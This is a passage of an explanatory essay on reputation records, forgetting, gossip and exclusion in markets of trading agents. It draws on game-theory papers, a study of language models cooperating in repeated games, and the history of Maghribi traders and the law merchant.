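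If G is less than L and agents see at least two past actions, cooperation is an equilibrium. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more, and some agents also defect after seeing one. Some must do so, because otherwise an agent could cheat occasionally and rarely have two defections appear in the same sample. But if all agents did, defection would spread, because with samples of two each defection would provoke about two more. In the variant, with samples of two and committed agents that act at random, Heller and Mohlin's formula implies that about 19% of agents should refuse after a single defection. In the borderline case, the standard game where G equals L, cooperation is possible but not evolutionarily stable, meaning that it may not survive when a small group of agents adopts a different strategy together.

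The 2021 paper by Clark and colleagues uses a stricter test, in which every agent must strictly prefer to follow its strategy even though the record contains errors. Where G is at least as large as L, as in the standard game, constant defection is the only equilibrium that passes. Where G is less than L, cooperation also requires either G below 1 or L above G + G². The variant fails because it is exactly at both limits, with G equal to 1 and L equal to 2. If the lone defector got 2.9 instead of 3, or the cheated agent −1.1 instead of −1, cooperation could be nearly complete.

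Errors and justified refusals gradually spoil the records of honest agents too, and a good record is worth less when few agents still have one. In the variant, Clark and colleagues' condition for honest agents to protect their records could be met only if more than 100% of agents still cooperated, which is impossible.

Their 2019 paper also analyses a simpler strategy, in which agents cooperate as long as both partners each have fewer than a fixed number of recorded defections. The strategy requires G to be less than L/(1 + L). That limit is 1/2 in the standard game and 2/3 in the variant, and neither game meets the condition.

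| Kind of equilibrium | Condition | Standard game | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always indifferent | none | possible | possible |
| Withstands a few committed agents | G < L | borderline | possible |
| Strict incentives despite errors | G < L, and either G < 1 or L > G + G² | fails | just fails |
| Fixed tolerance for defections | G < L/(1 + L) | fails | fails |

A small change to the record removes most of these difficulties. Heller and Mohlin show that if a record includes only an agent's conduct towards partners that cooperated, cooperation is an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. The record then omits an agent's refusals to cooperate with defectors. In Li and Lukyanov's model, an agent likewise gets a mark only for defecting against a cooperator.

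Sometimes nobody can establish who was at fault, and the record can show only that a deal ended in a dispute. Cooperation then requires G to be less than (L + 1)/2. The variant meets this condition, and the standard game lies exactly on the boundary. If G were above the boundary, partners would have to punish a recorded dispute more than half the time to deter cheating. Because each dispute appears on two records, the cheat's and the victim's, it would then cause more than one further dispute on average, and disputes would multiply.

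Agents can also refuse a deal. Clark and colleagues add an exit option to the prisoner's dilemma. If either side exits, both receive less than they would from mutual cooperation. First-order records are then enough. Agents have no incentive to exit when their partner is honest, so the record need not penalise exit, and agents can refuse to deal with cheats without damaging their own records. A purchasing agent exits when it declines to place an order. A record that listed declined orders and stolen prepayments together as "failed transactions" would lose this advantage.

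### Who writes the record

In the simplest arrangement, each agent keeps private notes on its own dealings, but this gives a very low q in a large market, as private grudges do. Gossip raises q by passing the notes on, and a shared ledger can raise it further by giving everyone the same entries.

Private judgements also diverge, and once two observers disagree about one agent, they may also disagree about anyone who deals with it. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight norms with agents that formed their own opinions and sometimes misperceived what they saw. Most of the eight were no longer stable, and even where one evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

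Disagreements between observers can spread quickly under stern judging. Suppose B defects against A. An observer that thinks A is bad approves of B, and an observer that thinks A is good condemns B. Under this rule, two observers that disagree about the partner always reach opposite verdicts on the agent, unless one of them misperceives the action. Suppose all observers start in agreement, watch every deal and misperceive 1% of actions independently. After each agent has acted ten times, two observers will disagree about roughly 17% of agents, and after fifty times about 43%. Eventually they will agree about only half of the agents, as they would by chance. Simple standing is more forgiving, because the partner's standing matters only when an agent defects.

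An error in a shared ledger doesn't cause this kind of drift. If the ledger wrongly lists A as a cheat, A suffers, but everyone can see why B refused to cooperate with A. Agents can also avoid the problem by passing on actions instead of verdicts. Heller and Mohlin's agents each see a different sample of a partner's past, as they might through gossip, and they cooperate without agreeing on who is good.

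Gossip and ledgers both depend on truthful reports. Clark and colleagues suggest that first-order information is relatively easy to get, because an agent that reports only on its partner does not affect its own record and so has no reason to lie. Honest reports that include the agent's own conduct are much harder to get. A supplier that kept a prepayment would like the record to show that the buyer never paid, which would make its theft look like a justified refusal. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a society can obtain such information. An agent with no reason to lie may also have no reason to report. Writing a report takes effort, and an agent whose principal competes with the supplier may not want other buyers to know that the supplier is reliable.

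Victims may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Pei cites research by Steven Tadelis, which found that bribes and harassment by sellers had significantly biased online ratings. Another study Pei cites found that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey showed that far more customers were dissatisfied. If buyers and sellers review each other, a seller can threaten to answer a bad review with one of its own. A platform can weaken that threat by publishing both reviews together, but this doesn't stop a seller from offering a refund in exchange for silence.

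Some silence is tolerable. Suppose each victim reports a defection with probability r, and one report is enough to mark the cheat for good. Each later partner then recognises the marked agent with probability q, as before. Honesty pays in the standard game if

δr(2q − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this condition holds if about 19% of victims report. If q is 1/2 or less, it fails even if every victim reports. A platform with an 80% readership where only 20% of victims report would therefore deter cheating better than one with a 50% readership where every victim reports. The calculation assumes that the reports are true, but fake reviewers can file false ones.

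### Records that agents can edit

An agent may also have some control over its own record, such as by choosing which testimonials to show a new customer or paying a dissatisfied one to withdraw a complaint. Even occasional deletion can seriously undermine cooperation. In Li and Lukyanov's example with 60% honest agents, one equilibrium had every strategic junior cooperating with unmarked partners. Their equations imply that this equilibrium disappears if more than one mark in nine is cleared before the next partner sees it. If every mark is cleared, Li and Lukyanov find that strategic agents always defect.

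Pei gives agents more control. After each interaction, an agent sees the signal its conduct produced, such as a review, and either discloses or erases it. It cannot invent signals. Partners see the disclosed signals, but not how many times the agent has played or when each signal arose. Pei proves that agents with sufficiently long expected lives almost always defect in every equilibrium, holding fixed how much they care about the future for reasons other than their own exit. This is true even though an agent can't collect a thousand good reviews without having behaved well a thousand times.

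In the proof, an agent can always keep its present record by erasing whatever comes next, so its expected future payoff never falls. Others therefore can't punish it for defecting, only reward it for cooperating by raising that payoff. In the standard game, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1. At δ = 0.9, the reward must raise its average future payoff by about 0.11 to make up for this. Payoffs range from 0 to 3, so there is room for at most 27 such increases. An agent that expects 1,000 interactions will therefore cooperate in fewer than 3% of them.

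This limit matters less for agents that trade very often. For example, a company that makes 200 purchases a week and discounts the future by 5% a year discounts almost nothing per purchase. The bound on cooperation applies only if the company expects to stay in business for more than about 40 years.

Pei also shows that agents that can erase signals never cooperate if G is no greater than L and records are first-order. This holds in both the standard game and the variant, at any lifespan, but the result considers only equilibria that survive small random changes in each agent's payoffs. An agent with the best possible record always defects, so others could reward it only by cooperating with a partner they know will defect. If G is no greater than L, anyone willing to do that is willing to cooperate with everybody, so agents with the best record are treated no better than those with the worst.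 First-order records work better with L greater than G when agents can't erase signals, but when they can, some cooperation survives only if G is greater than L and lifespans are intermediate.

These results require that an erased signal leave no trace in the record. Pei gives Yelp as an example, since it prominently displays how many ratings a restaurant has but not how many people ate there. The theorem doesn't cover a record that also shows the number of completed deals. If a supplier has 500 deals and 430 reviews, a buyer can see that 70 reviews are missing and can treat them as complaints. Dates can also show that reviews are missing if they reveal a gap. The theorem also doesn't apply if erasing a signal is expensive enough or impossible.

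The count of a supplier's deals has to come from somebody else, such as the service that processed the payments. Otherwise the supplier could leave out a deal along with the complaint about it. Treating every missing review as a complaint penalises honest suppliers whose customers didn't write a review. A platform can reduce this problem by recording deliveries automatically, so that an entry is rarely missing unless somebody has removed it.

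## How much of the past an agent should use

Keeping every entry forever and showing them all to every buyer isn't always wise, even for a platform that records deliveries automatically. How much the platform stores, how much a buyer can see and how much the buyer acts on are separate choices. In 2008, eBay changed its reputation indicator to cover only the past year but left older feedback available to anyone who looked for it (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021, *Memory and Markets*). A purchasing agent may use even less of the record, because its software selects which entries go into the prompt.

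Storing everything does little harm, apart from cost and privacy. The arguments for a short or vague memory apply to what partners see and what they act on.

### Penalties with an expiry date

*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies large societies where agents meet at random and records of past offences last for a limited time. To deter cheating, partners should exclude an offender temporarily. But near the end of the exclusion period, a partner can profit by trusting the offender.

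Suppose a buyer decides whether to prepay, and the supplier then decides whether to ship. The payoffs are those of the standard game, with 1 each if the buyer doesn't prepay. The record shows whether the supplier kept a payment in the last three rounds, and when, and buyers are supposed to refuse it for those three rounds. At δ = 0.7, this costs a cheat 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 = 1.53, which is more than the 1 it gains. However, the threat unravels:

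1. In the third round after the theft, the supplier is about to regain a clean record. If a buyer prepays, the supplier will ship, because another theft would restart the exclusion. The buyer gets 2 instead of 1, so it prepays.
2. Once all buyers do this, the exclusion lasts only two rounds and costs a cheat 1.19. A supplier in its second round is now the one about to return, and it would ship for the same reason, so buyers prepay then as well.
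3. The exclusion now lasts one round and costs 0.7, which is less than the gain from cheating. Suppliers keep the money, and buyers stop prepaying anyone.

Bhaskar and Thomas prove that with accurate records of limited length, no equilibrium that survives small random changes in payoffs can sustain trust.

The proposed remedy is a less precise record. Suppose it shows only that the supplier cheated at some point in the last three rounds. A supplier that cheated one round ago will be excluded for two more rounds even if it behaves well, so cheating again adds only one round of exclusion, a loss of 0.34. It would therefore keep a new payment. So would a supplier that cheated two rounds ago, which would lose 0.83. Only a supplier that cheated three rounds ago would ship. If suppliers with this record are split evenly among the three groups, a buyer that prepays one gets 0.67 on average, so it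 does better to refuse and get 1.

This works only if enough of the marked suppliers would cheat again. At δ = 0.9, two thirds of them would ship, and buyers would again prefer to prepay. Bhaskar and Thomas (2017) apply the same idea to lending in *The Design of Credit Information Systems*. They find that giving defaulters an occasional loan can help, because it raises the share of likely re-offenders among them. In a 2018 version, they report that their results extend to many games in which one side moves first, as a buyer that prepays does.

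Dates help buyers notice deleted reviews, but buyers can also use the date of an offence to work out when the offender will be safe to deal with again. A platform could publish the number of completed deals and withhold the dates of complaints.

### Rebuilding a reputation in order to cheat again

Short records also allow an opportunist to cheat, behave well until the offence drops off the record, and cheat again. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market where each new partner sees only the last few periods of a long-lived player's conduct. In this model, partners gradually trust an opportunist more, even though they know it is one.

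In the table's example, nine in ten suppliers are honest by nature, δ is 0.9, and buyers see a supplier's last three deals. Buyers choose how much to order, and the gains from trading and from cheating are proportional to order size. After a theft, each buyer places the largest order that the opportunist would still rather ship than steal.

| Round | Supplier's visible record | Size of order | What the opportunist does |
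|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 100% | keeps the payment |
| 2 | theft one deal ago | 49% | ships |
| 3 | theft two deals ago | 76% | ships |
| 4 | theft three deals ago | 92% | ships |
| 5 | clean | 100% | keeps the payment |

The buyers in rounds 2 to 4 know the supplier is an opportunist, but they still make money. Their orders can grow because the supplier has more to lose by cheating as the next full-sized order gets closer. The buyer in round 5 can't distinguish the opportunist from an honest supplier and loses its payment. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. Informed buyers inflate it at the expense of uninformed buyers who come later, and none of the earlier buyers has a reason to end it.

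Longer records make the cycle less profitable. For an opportunist with a clean record, the cycle in the table is worth 10.84 in total, compared with 10 for always shipping. These totals count only what the supplier earns beyond what it would get without trading. If buyers could see ten deals, the cycle would be worth 10.01, and the opportunist would cheat one buyer in eleven instead of one in four.

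Limited memory can also stop partners from learning what an agent is like. With unlimited memory, accumulating evidence eventually corrects a false reputation. *Learning under Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2009) shows that a player with bounded memory may never learn anything about its partner if the game is noisy enough.

### When old complaints should expire

Permanent records cause a different problem when agents change. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, each seller is either good or bad, and its quality can change at random from time to time. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth and report what they received.

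Suppose 40% of sellers are good. A good product is worth 2 to a buyer and a bad one nothing, and the seller needs a price of at least 1. Buyers therefore buy only if they think the seller has at least a 50% chance of being good. Each seller has about ten opportunities to sell per year, and its quality is redrawn about once a year. With permanent records, a seller's decline looks like this:

- **Month 0:** The seller's quality has slipped, and a buyer reports a bad product. The next buyer puts the chance that the seller is good at zero.
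- **Month 6:** The chance has risen to 16%, because the seller may have improved since then.
- **Month 12:** The chance is 25%.
- **Later:** The chance approaches 40% but never reaches 50%. Nobody buys, so nobody can discover that the seller has improved.

Every seller eventually has a bad spell, so trade dies out. This assumes that a seller won't sell at a loss to earn a new review.

Trade can continue if the platform deletes complaints after a time, so that buyers can't tell these sellers from others with no record. By Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas, complaints in this example must stay visible for at least 19 days, and total welfare is highest if they stay visible for about 250 days. By then the seller still has only a 20% chance of being good. Somebody has to buy from such sellers to find out which of them have improved, but a buyer that knew the odds would refuse, because the information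 mostly benefits later buyers.

Good reviews should disappear sooner, after at most about 60 days in the example. Visible good reviews separate good sellers from those with no record. If they last too long, so few good sellers are left without a record that nobody buys from that group, and sellers whose complaints have expired can't return to the market. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that the platform could do just as well by replacing the reviews with a recommendation to buy or not.

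Researchers disagree about which records to keep. According to Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi modelled credit records in 2015 and favoured forgetting defaults but keeping repayments forever. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, that policy destroys a market where average quality is low. If average quality is high enough for buyers to trust an unknown seller, trade can survive under a wide range of policies.

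The model fits AI agents reasonably well in one respect, because a developer can change how an agent performs by replacing the AI model behind a familiar name. It is less useful for studying deliberate theft, because sellers don't decide deal by deal whether to cheat. That is also true of an extension in which sellers can raise their quality through costly effort, where the results hold if the cost is low enough.

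### Long histories in the prompt

Language models can also react badly to a long history of their own dealings. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games against copies of themselves. The models could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination three times. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt included this probability and instructions to maximise long-run payoff and to reason before choosing.

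One game was the standard game with payoffs multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher one a penalty of 2. In the trust game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they both defect. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in all four games at δ = 0.63, so δ = 0.99 is more than enough.

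Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In those combinations, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. The table shows some of the results.

| Game and model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
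| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |

The prisoner's dilemma was the game least affected by history length. Five of the seven models cooperated almost 100% of the time whether they saw one round or 80. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about the sixth, Mistral-7B, which they list among the consistent cooperators in this game but also count among the 18 declines. Counting it as a decline fits their own rule better, since a model must cooperate at least 95% of the time at every history length to count as unaffected. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model whose cooperation collapsed in the standard game.

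Cooperation still required some memory. With no history, the models mostly defected in the public goods and trust games. Liu and colleagues think long histories do harm because one defection provokes another, and both then stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B with two rounds visible tried cooperating to break a run of defections. With 80 visible, it noted that its partner always defected, and it kept defecting too. People may have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Shuangmei Ma and others in which too long a memory reduced cooperation.

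To separate the length of the history from its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, this raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B, although GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3%. Cooperation fell as the researchers restored more of the real history. All five models in this test also cooperated more when shown the 78 invented rounds and two real ones than when shown only the two real ones, so a long history increases cooperation if the rounds in it are cooperative.

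The models' reasoning also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues searched 378,000 written explanations for words about the future and words about risk or past patterns. Words about the future were more common in combinations where cooperation survived. But a model that is already cooperating will write more about mutual benefit, so they tested whether this reasoning increases cooperation by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

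This training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. The researchers selected explanations for their style, not the action chosen, but 98% of the explanations in that style ended in cooperation. The trained model also played copies of itself, so its scores do not show whether it would stop cooperating with a partner that kept cheating.

In another test, the models chose without writing out any reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning, compared with 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning generally makes the decline worse. Gemma-3-12B was one exception, contributing 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it.

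An agent that forgets can do worse when its partner remembers. When Liu and colleagues paired copies of Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game, the copy that saw two rounds of history cooperated 32% of the time, while the copy that saw 80 cooperated only 4% of the time. If a company shortens its own agent's memory, the agent may therefore keep cooperating and get little in return.

These results come from fixed partners that ran the same model and saw a history of their own games. Strangers consulting a public record face a different problem, because most of what they read is about deals with other agents. The models Liu and colleagues tested are well behind the strongest available in late 2026, and they ran each combination only three times, which is few given how much results varied with long histories.

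### Ways to forgive

The simplest way to forget is a fixed window, which shows only the last few deals. It limits how long one accident can spoil a relationship, and GPT-OSS-20B cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma, 99.1% of the time, when it could see a single past round. If the record is public, however, partners can see when a penalty is about to end, and an opportunist can work out how many good deals it needs before it can cheat again. If the window counts deals regardless of size, a supplier can hide a large theft by filling a few small orders.

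Gradually reducing the weight of old entries avoids a sudden expiry. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, the weight of a complaint should fall exponentially at the rate sellers change. If quality is redrawn about once a year, a complaint loses half its weight in about eight months. If it is redrawn every three months, perhaps because the developer keeps replacing the model, the complaint loses half its weight in about two months. But gradual decay doesn't restore trade in a market where average quality is low. The buyers in the example already discount old complaints this way and still refuse to buy. Decay also rests on the assumption that the agent may have changed, but an opportunist with a newly clean record is as dishonest as before.

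A summary replaces the list of deals with a grade or a recommendation. It can hide the date of an offence and group returning sellers with new ones. It would also keep dozens of rounds of retaliation out of a language model's prompt. Liu and colleagues suggested summaries and selective forgetting as remedies but did not test them. Their invented histories gave the models false information, whereas an accurate summary might have to include the fact that a partner defected in 60 of the last 80 rounds, and a model could react just as badly to that.

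A platform could combine these methods by storing every deal with its date but showing buyers only an undated grade. Each buyer's software could then add the last two or three rounds with that supplier. This works only if buyers can't get the full record elsewhere. If the same deals are on a public ledger, a buyer can work out when each supplier's penalty will end and profit by trusting the supplier just before then.

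## Refusing to deal with defectors

Exclusion means other agents refuse to deal with a recorded defector, either temporarily or permanently. Buyers that break a boycott for profit weaken any punishment that relies on traders turning down deals, so exclusion works only if the other agents have their own reasons to refuse.

An agent that retaliates with grim trigger keeps playing with the cheat but always defects, so both get 1 a round in the standard game. An agent that excludes a cheat doesn't play with it and can look for another partner, while the cheat gets whatever it can earn elsewhere.

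When a group fines a cheat, the cheat pays and trade continues. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, point out that a fine benefits the rest of the group, whereas expelling a useful member hurts everyone who stays. But a group often has no legal power to take a member's property, and then it can only stop dealing with the member.

### What exclusion costs a cheat

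Let w be the outside payoff, which is what an excluded agent still earns per round. In the standard game, an agent that cheats once and then faces permanent exclusion gains 1 now and loses 2 − w in each later round. Honesty pays if

δ(2 − w)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/(3 − w).

If exclusion lasts only T rounds, the loss is (2 − w)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ), which must again be at least 1.

| Outside payoff w | Lowest δ at which permanent exclusion deters | Shortest exclusion that deters at δ = 0.9 |
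|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 round |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 1.8 | 0.83 | 8 rounds |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | none |

When w is 1, an excluded agent earns the same as from mutual defection, so the threshold is the same as for grim trigger. Exclusion is a stronger threat than grim trigger when w is below 1 and a weaker one when w is above 1. A supplier that depends on a single marketplace has a low w. A supplier that can move to a rival marketplace with separate records, or return under a new name, may have a w close to 2 and lose almost nothing from exclusion.

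The outside payoff, w, also depends on how many traders ignore the record. If 30% of them still trust a known cheat, and the cheat earns 1 a round otherwise, w is 1.6 and the threshold rises to 0.71. In a large market, a trader loses little by refusing a cheat, because another partner is easy to find, but the cheat can also more easily find somebody who hasn't checked the record.

### Why anyone would refuse

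An agent that expects a cheat to cheat again has a reason to refuse to deal with it. Refusing is harder to justify when the cheat would behave well this time, perhaps because it wants to repair its record. An honest partner would then get a payoff of 2 from dealing with it, but might get only 1 from refusing if no other partner is available. The agent that refuses takes this loss, while all traders benefit from deterring future cheats, so each would prefer to leave the refusing to others. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem because agents free ride on punishment rather than on cooperation itself.

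One solution is to punish agents that fail to punish. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, each round begins with a vote, and a single vote against a member expels it for that round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Under a strategy called Banishment, members cooperate and vote against any member that defected in the previous round. They also vote against any member that failed to vote against a defector or that voted against an innocent member. Letting a defector stay would benefit the whole group, but only the member that failed to vote against it would be punished, so each member votes as the strategy requires.

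Banishment can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. All members defect in the last round, so they lose nothing by expelling someone before it. They can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the next-to-last round. This deters defection in that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The threat works only if members would rather stay in a group where everyone defects than be outside it. With the standard game's payoffs and little discounting, the payoff outside the group, w, must be below 0. This can happen if, for instance, an expelled supplier still has to pay its running costs.

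Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that members lose nothing by voting. In the last round, members are indifferent about expelling a cheat, so even a small loss from voting would stop them, and cooperation would then unravel. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", a small satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, removes this indifference and makes cooperation the only equilibrium outcome until the last round. A company could replace this morality by instructing its purchasing agent to refuse known cheats. But the company would lose some profitable deals, so it has the same reason to free-ride that its agent had.

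### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants from North Africa west of Egypt who sent goods across the Mediterranean to agents in distant ports. An agent could sell the goods and lie about the price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that agents stayed honest because a cheat would lose business with the whole group of traders. His explanation does not require anyone to punish those who deal with cheats.

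A merchant has to pay a known cheat more than an agent with a clean record to keep it honest. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 10, δ is 0.9, and each job has a 20% chance per round of ending for reasons beyond anyone's control. An agent with a clean record finds another job at once. If its pay exceeds its outside earnings by x per round, cheating costs it future payments worth 9x, so it stays honest if x is at least 1.11. A known cheat that nobody else will employ loses its extra pay when the job ends, so cheating again costs it only 2.57x, and the merchant would have to offer at least 3.89 extra per round. Each merchant therefore saves money by hiring an agent with a clean record.

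This reasoning is self-fulfilling. If merchants expect one another to hire known cheats, a cheat has as much to lose as anyone else and needs no extra pay to stay honest, so no merchant has a reason to refuse to hire one. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, calls the belief that nobody will hire a cheat "collectivist" and the belief that only those close to the victim will respond "individualistic". Similarly, in a market of AI agents, a supplier's past thefts might give a buyer reason to avoid it only if the buyer expects others to avoid it too.

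Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders worked this way. The evidence comes mainly from letters that survived in a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, argue that the traders also relied on courts and that none of Greif's five main cases shows collective punishment by the whole group.

The best-known case concerns Abun, a trader in Jerusalem. He complained in a letter of 1055 that people kept repeating an accusation that he had taken a Maghribi's money. Greif wrote in 1989 that merchants as far away as Sicily had cut ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie find that only one correspondent stopped writing, and that he was doing business with Abun again within four years. They also read the letter as evidence that the accusers went to court. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" meant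 a hall where people gathered. He also cites another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody in the region would become his trading partner.

In another case, a Tunisian trader named Yahya complained that people who owed him money were withholding it after a merchant accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Some traders also appear to have disregarded a bad reputation. A merchant in Palermo wrote to his partner that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said.

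The letters support a limited version of Greif's account. Traders who had no part in a dispute did sometimes act on news of it. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif says that he always recognised that the traders used courts, and that his disagreement with them is about how much courts mattered. There is much weaker evidence that the whole group joined in, or that they did so because of the cost of keeping known cheats honest. The closest support for that reason is a letter of about 1050 in which a trader defended a colleague's agent and wrote that the affair worried everyone. Greif takes this to mean that an agent with a bad name would have been more likely to cheat the others too.

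### The law merchant

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed a different solution in 1990, in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. They modelled the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant towns often met only once. A private judge, the law merchant, keeps records but has no power to force anyone to pay. Each deal goes as follows:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
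2. They trade. A merchant that paid for the enquiry can bring a complaint if the other cheats, again for a fee.
3. The judge decides the case and can order the cheat to pay compensation.
4. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this, and later partners that enquire will defect against it.

Suppose merchants play the standard game at δ = 0.9, an enquiry costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 and the compensation is 2. A merchant that cheats and then pays compensation ends up with 1 instead of 2, before fees, so cheating isn't worthwhile. Refusing to pay would save it 2 now but lose it 0.9 in every later round, a discounted total of 8.1, so it pays the compensation. The victim complains because it recovers 2 for a fee of 0.5. Merchants also pay for the enquiry, because a merchant that skips it loses the right to complain and its partner can then cheat it safely.

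The arrangement gives merchants a reason to look up records and report offences, whereas many other schemes assume they will. It also uses exclusion only as a last resort, so honest merchants rarely have to turn down a deal. But it depends on the judge being honest and able to discover who cheated. A dishonest judge could demand bribes by threatening to record false judgments. The Champagne fairs also had courts run by public authorities, so the model is better evidence of what private judges could do than of what kept merchants honest there.

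A trading platform for AI agents could fill a similar role, and would have more power if it held deposits. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) compares punishment by the community with punishment by specialised enforcers. When enforcers are effective enough, it is best for them to punish an offender once, without the community joining in. The community's threat to withdraw cooperation still helps discipline the enforcers. Traders might, for example, leave a platform that didn't investigate complaints.

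### Victims who keep quiet

Exclusion also requires victims to tell others what happened. A victim may stay silent because it fears retaliation. In the model in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016), a victim may also hide the offence so that it can cheat somebody else.

The example has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third player sees nothing of their meetings. At each meeting, both players choose a level of effort. Effort a lowers a player's own payoff by a² and raises its partner's by a + a². If both choose a, each gains a, while a player that makes no effort against a partner that chooses a gains a + a². The players can hide past meetings but cannot invent or alter them.

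Suppose each pair meets once a month on average and the players discount the future at 10% a month. If only the victim punishes a cheat, the players can sustain effort of at most 10. If victims had to report everything and the third player always joined in the punishment, the limit would be 20. It falls to about 13.2 if Ann can cheat Bob, hide this from Carol and perhaps cheat her too.

But Bob has no reason to report Ann at that level. If he tells Carol, they both exclude Ann forever. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 10, which is worth 110 to Bob in total. If he keeps quiet, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and Bob can cheat her and get 188 at once. Carol can rely on Bob's reports only if effort is at most 10, the level each pair could sustain without reports. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion has the same limit in larger groups.

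Allowing cheats to return gives victims a reason to report. If Bob expects to work with Ann again, he could lose that business too by cheating Carol. With these numbers, Ali and Miller's theorem guarantees that temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion in groups of four or more. In the equilibrium they construct, each excluded player returns at a random time, separately from the others. If everyone returned at the same moment, the construction would do no better than punishment by victims alone, because Bob could cheat Carol and still return as soon as Ann did.

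Ali and Miller's argument assumes that victims trade with the agents they could warn. A purchasing agent that only buys can't cheat another buyer in this way. Permanent exclusion also becomes effective if traders publicly record each meeting with a time stamp and can prove how both sides behaved. Others can then treat a missing report as evidence of cheating. A public list of meetings isn't enough without such proof, because both the cheat and its victim would prefer to claim that they cooperated.

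### Length and mistakes

Longer exclusion deters cheating more strongly, but it also harms honest agents more when the record is wrong. Suppose that δ is 0.9, w is 1 and the record wrongly shows an honest agent defecting in 2% of the rounds it plays. The table compares different lengths of exclusion under these assumptions. The two middle columns leave out the effect of these errors on the value of honesty, but that effect is small for short exclusions.

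| Length of exclusion | Loss to a cheat | Share of defections the record must catch | Share of time honest agents are out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.90 | cannot deter | 2% |
| 2 rounds | 1.71 | 58% | 4% |
| 5 rounds | 3.69 | 27% | 9% |
| 20 rounds | 7.91 | 13% | 29% |
| Permanent | 9.00 | 11% | eventually 100% |

When exclusion lasts two rounds, an honest agent plays for 50 rounds on average before a false entry excludes it, then misses two rounds and returns. Permanent exclusion would remove it at the first false entry. A company that makes 200 purchases a week would, on average, reach that entry in less than two days.

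Two rounds of exclusion are enough if victims report most defections. If they report only a third, exclusion must last at least four rounds, and honest agents spend about 7% of their time excluded. Better reporting also protects honest agents, because it allows shorter exclusions.

These figures assume that partners refuse the agent for the whole penalty. Bhaskar and Thomas showed that partners may not refuse if they can see when the penalty ends. A platform could avoid this problem by barring the agent from the marketplace, so exclusion would not depend on each buyer's decision.

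### Experiments with people

People seem more willing to punish than self-interest would predict. In 2005, Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman published an experiment in which groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a public goods game, choosing each round how much of an endowment to put into a shared fund. In one version, members could vote to expel others, who then played in a separate group with half the endowment. The threat of expulsion raised contributions to nearly 100% of the endowment, far above the level in groups without expulsion.

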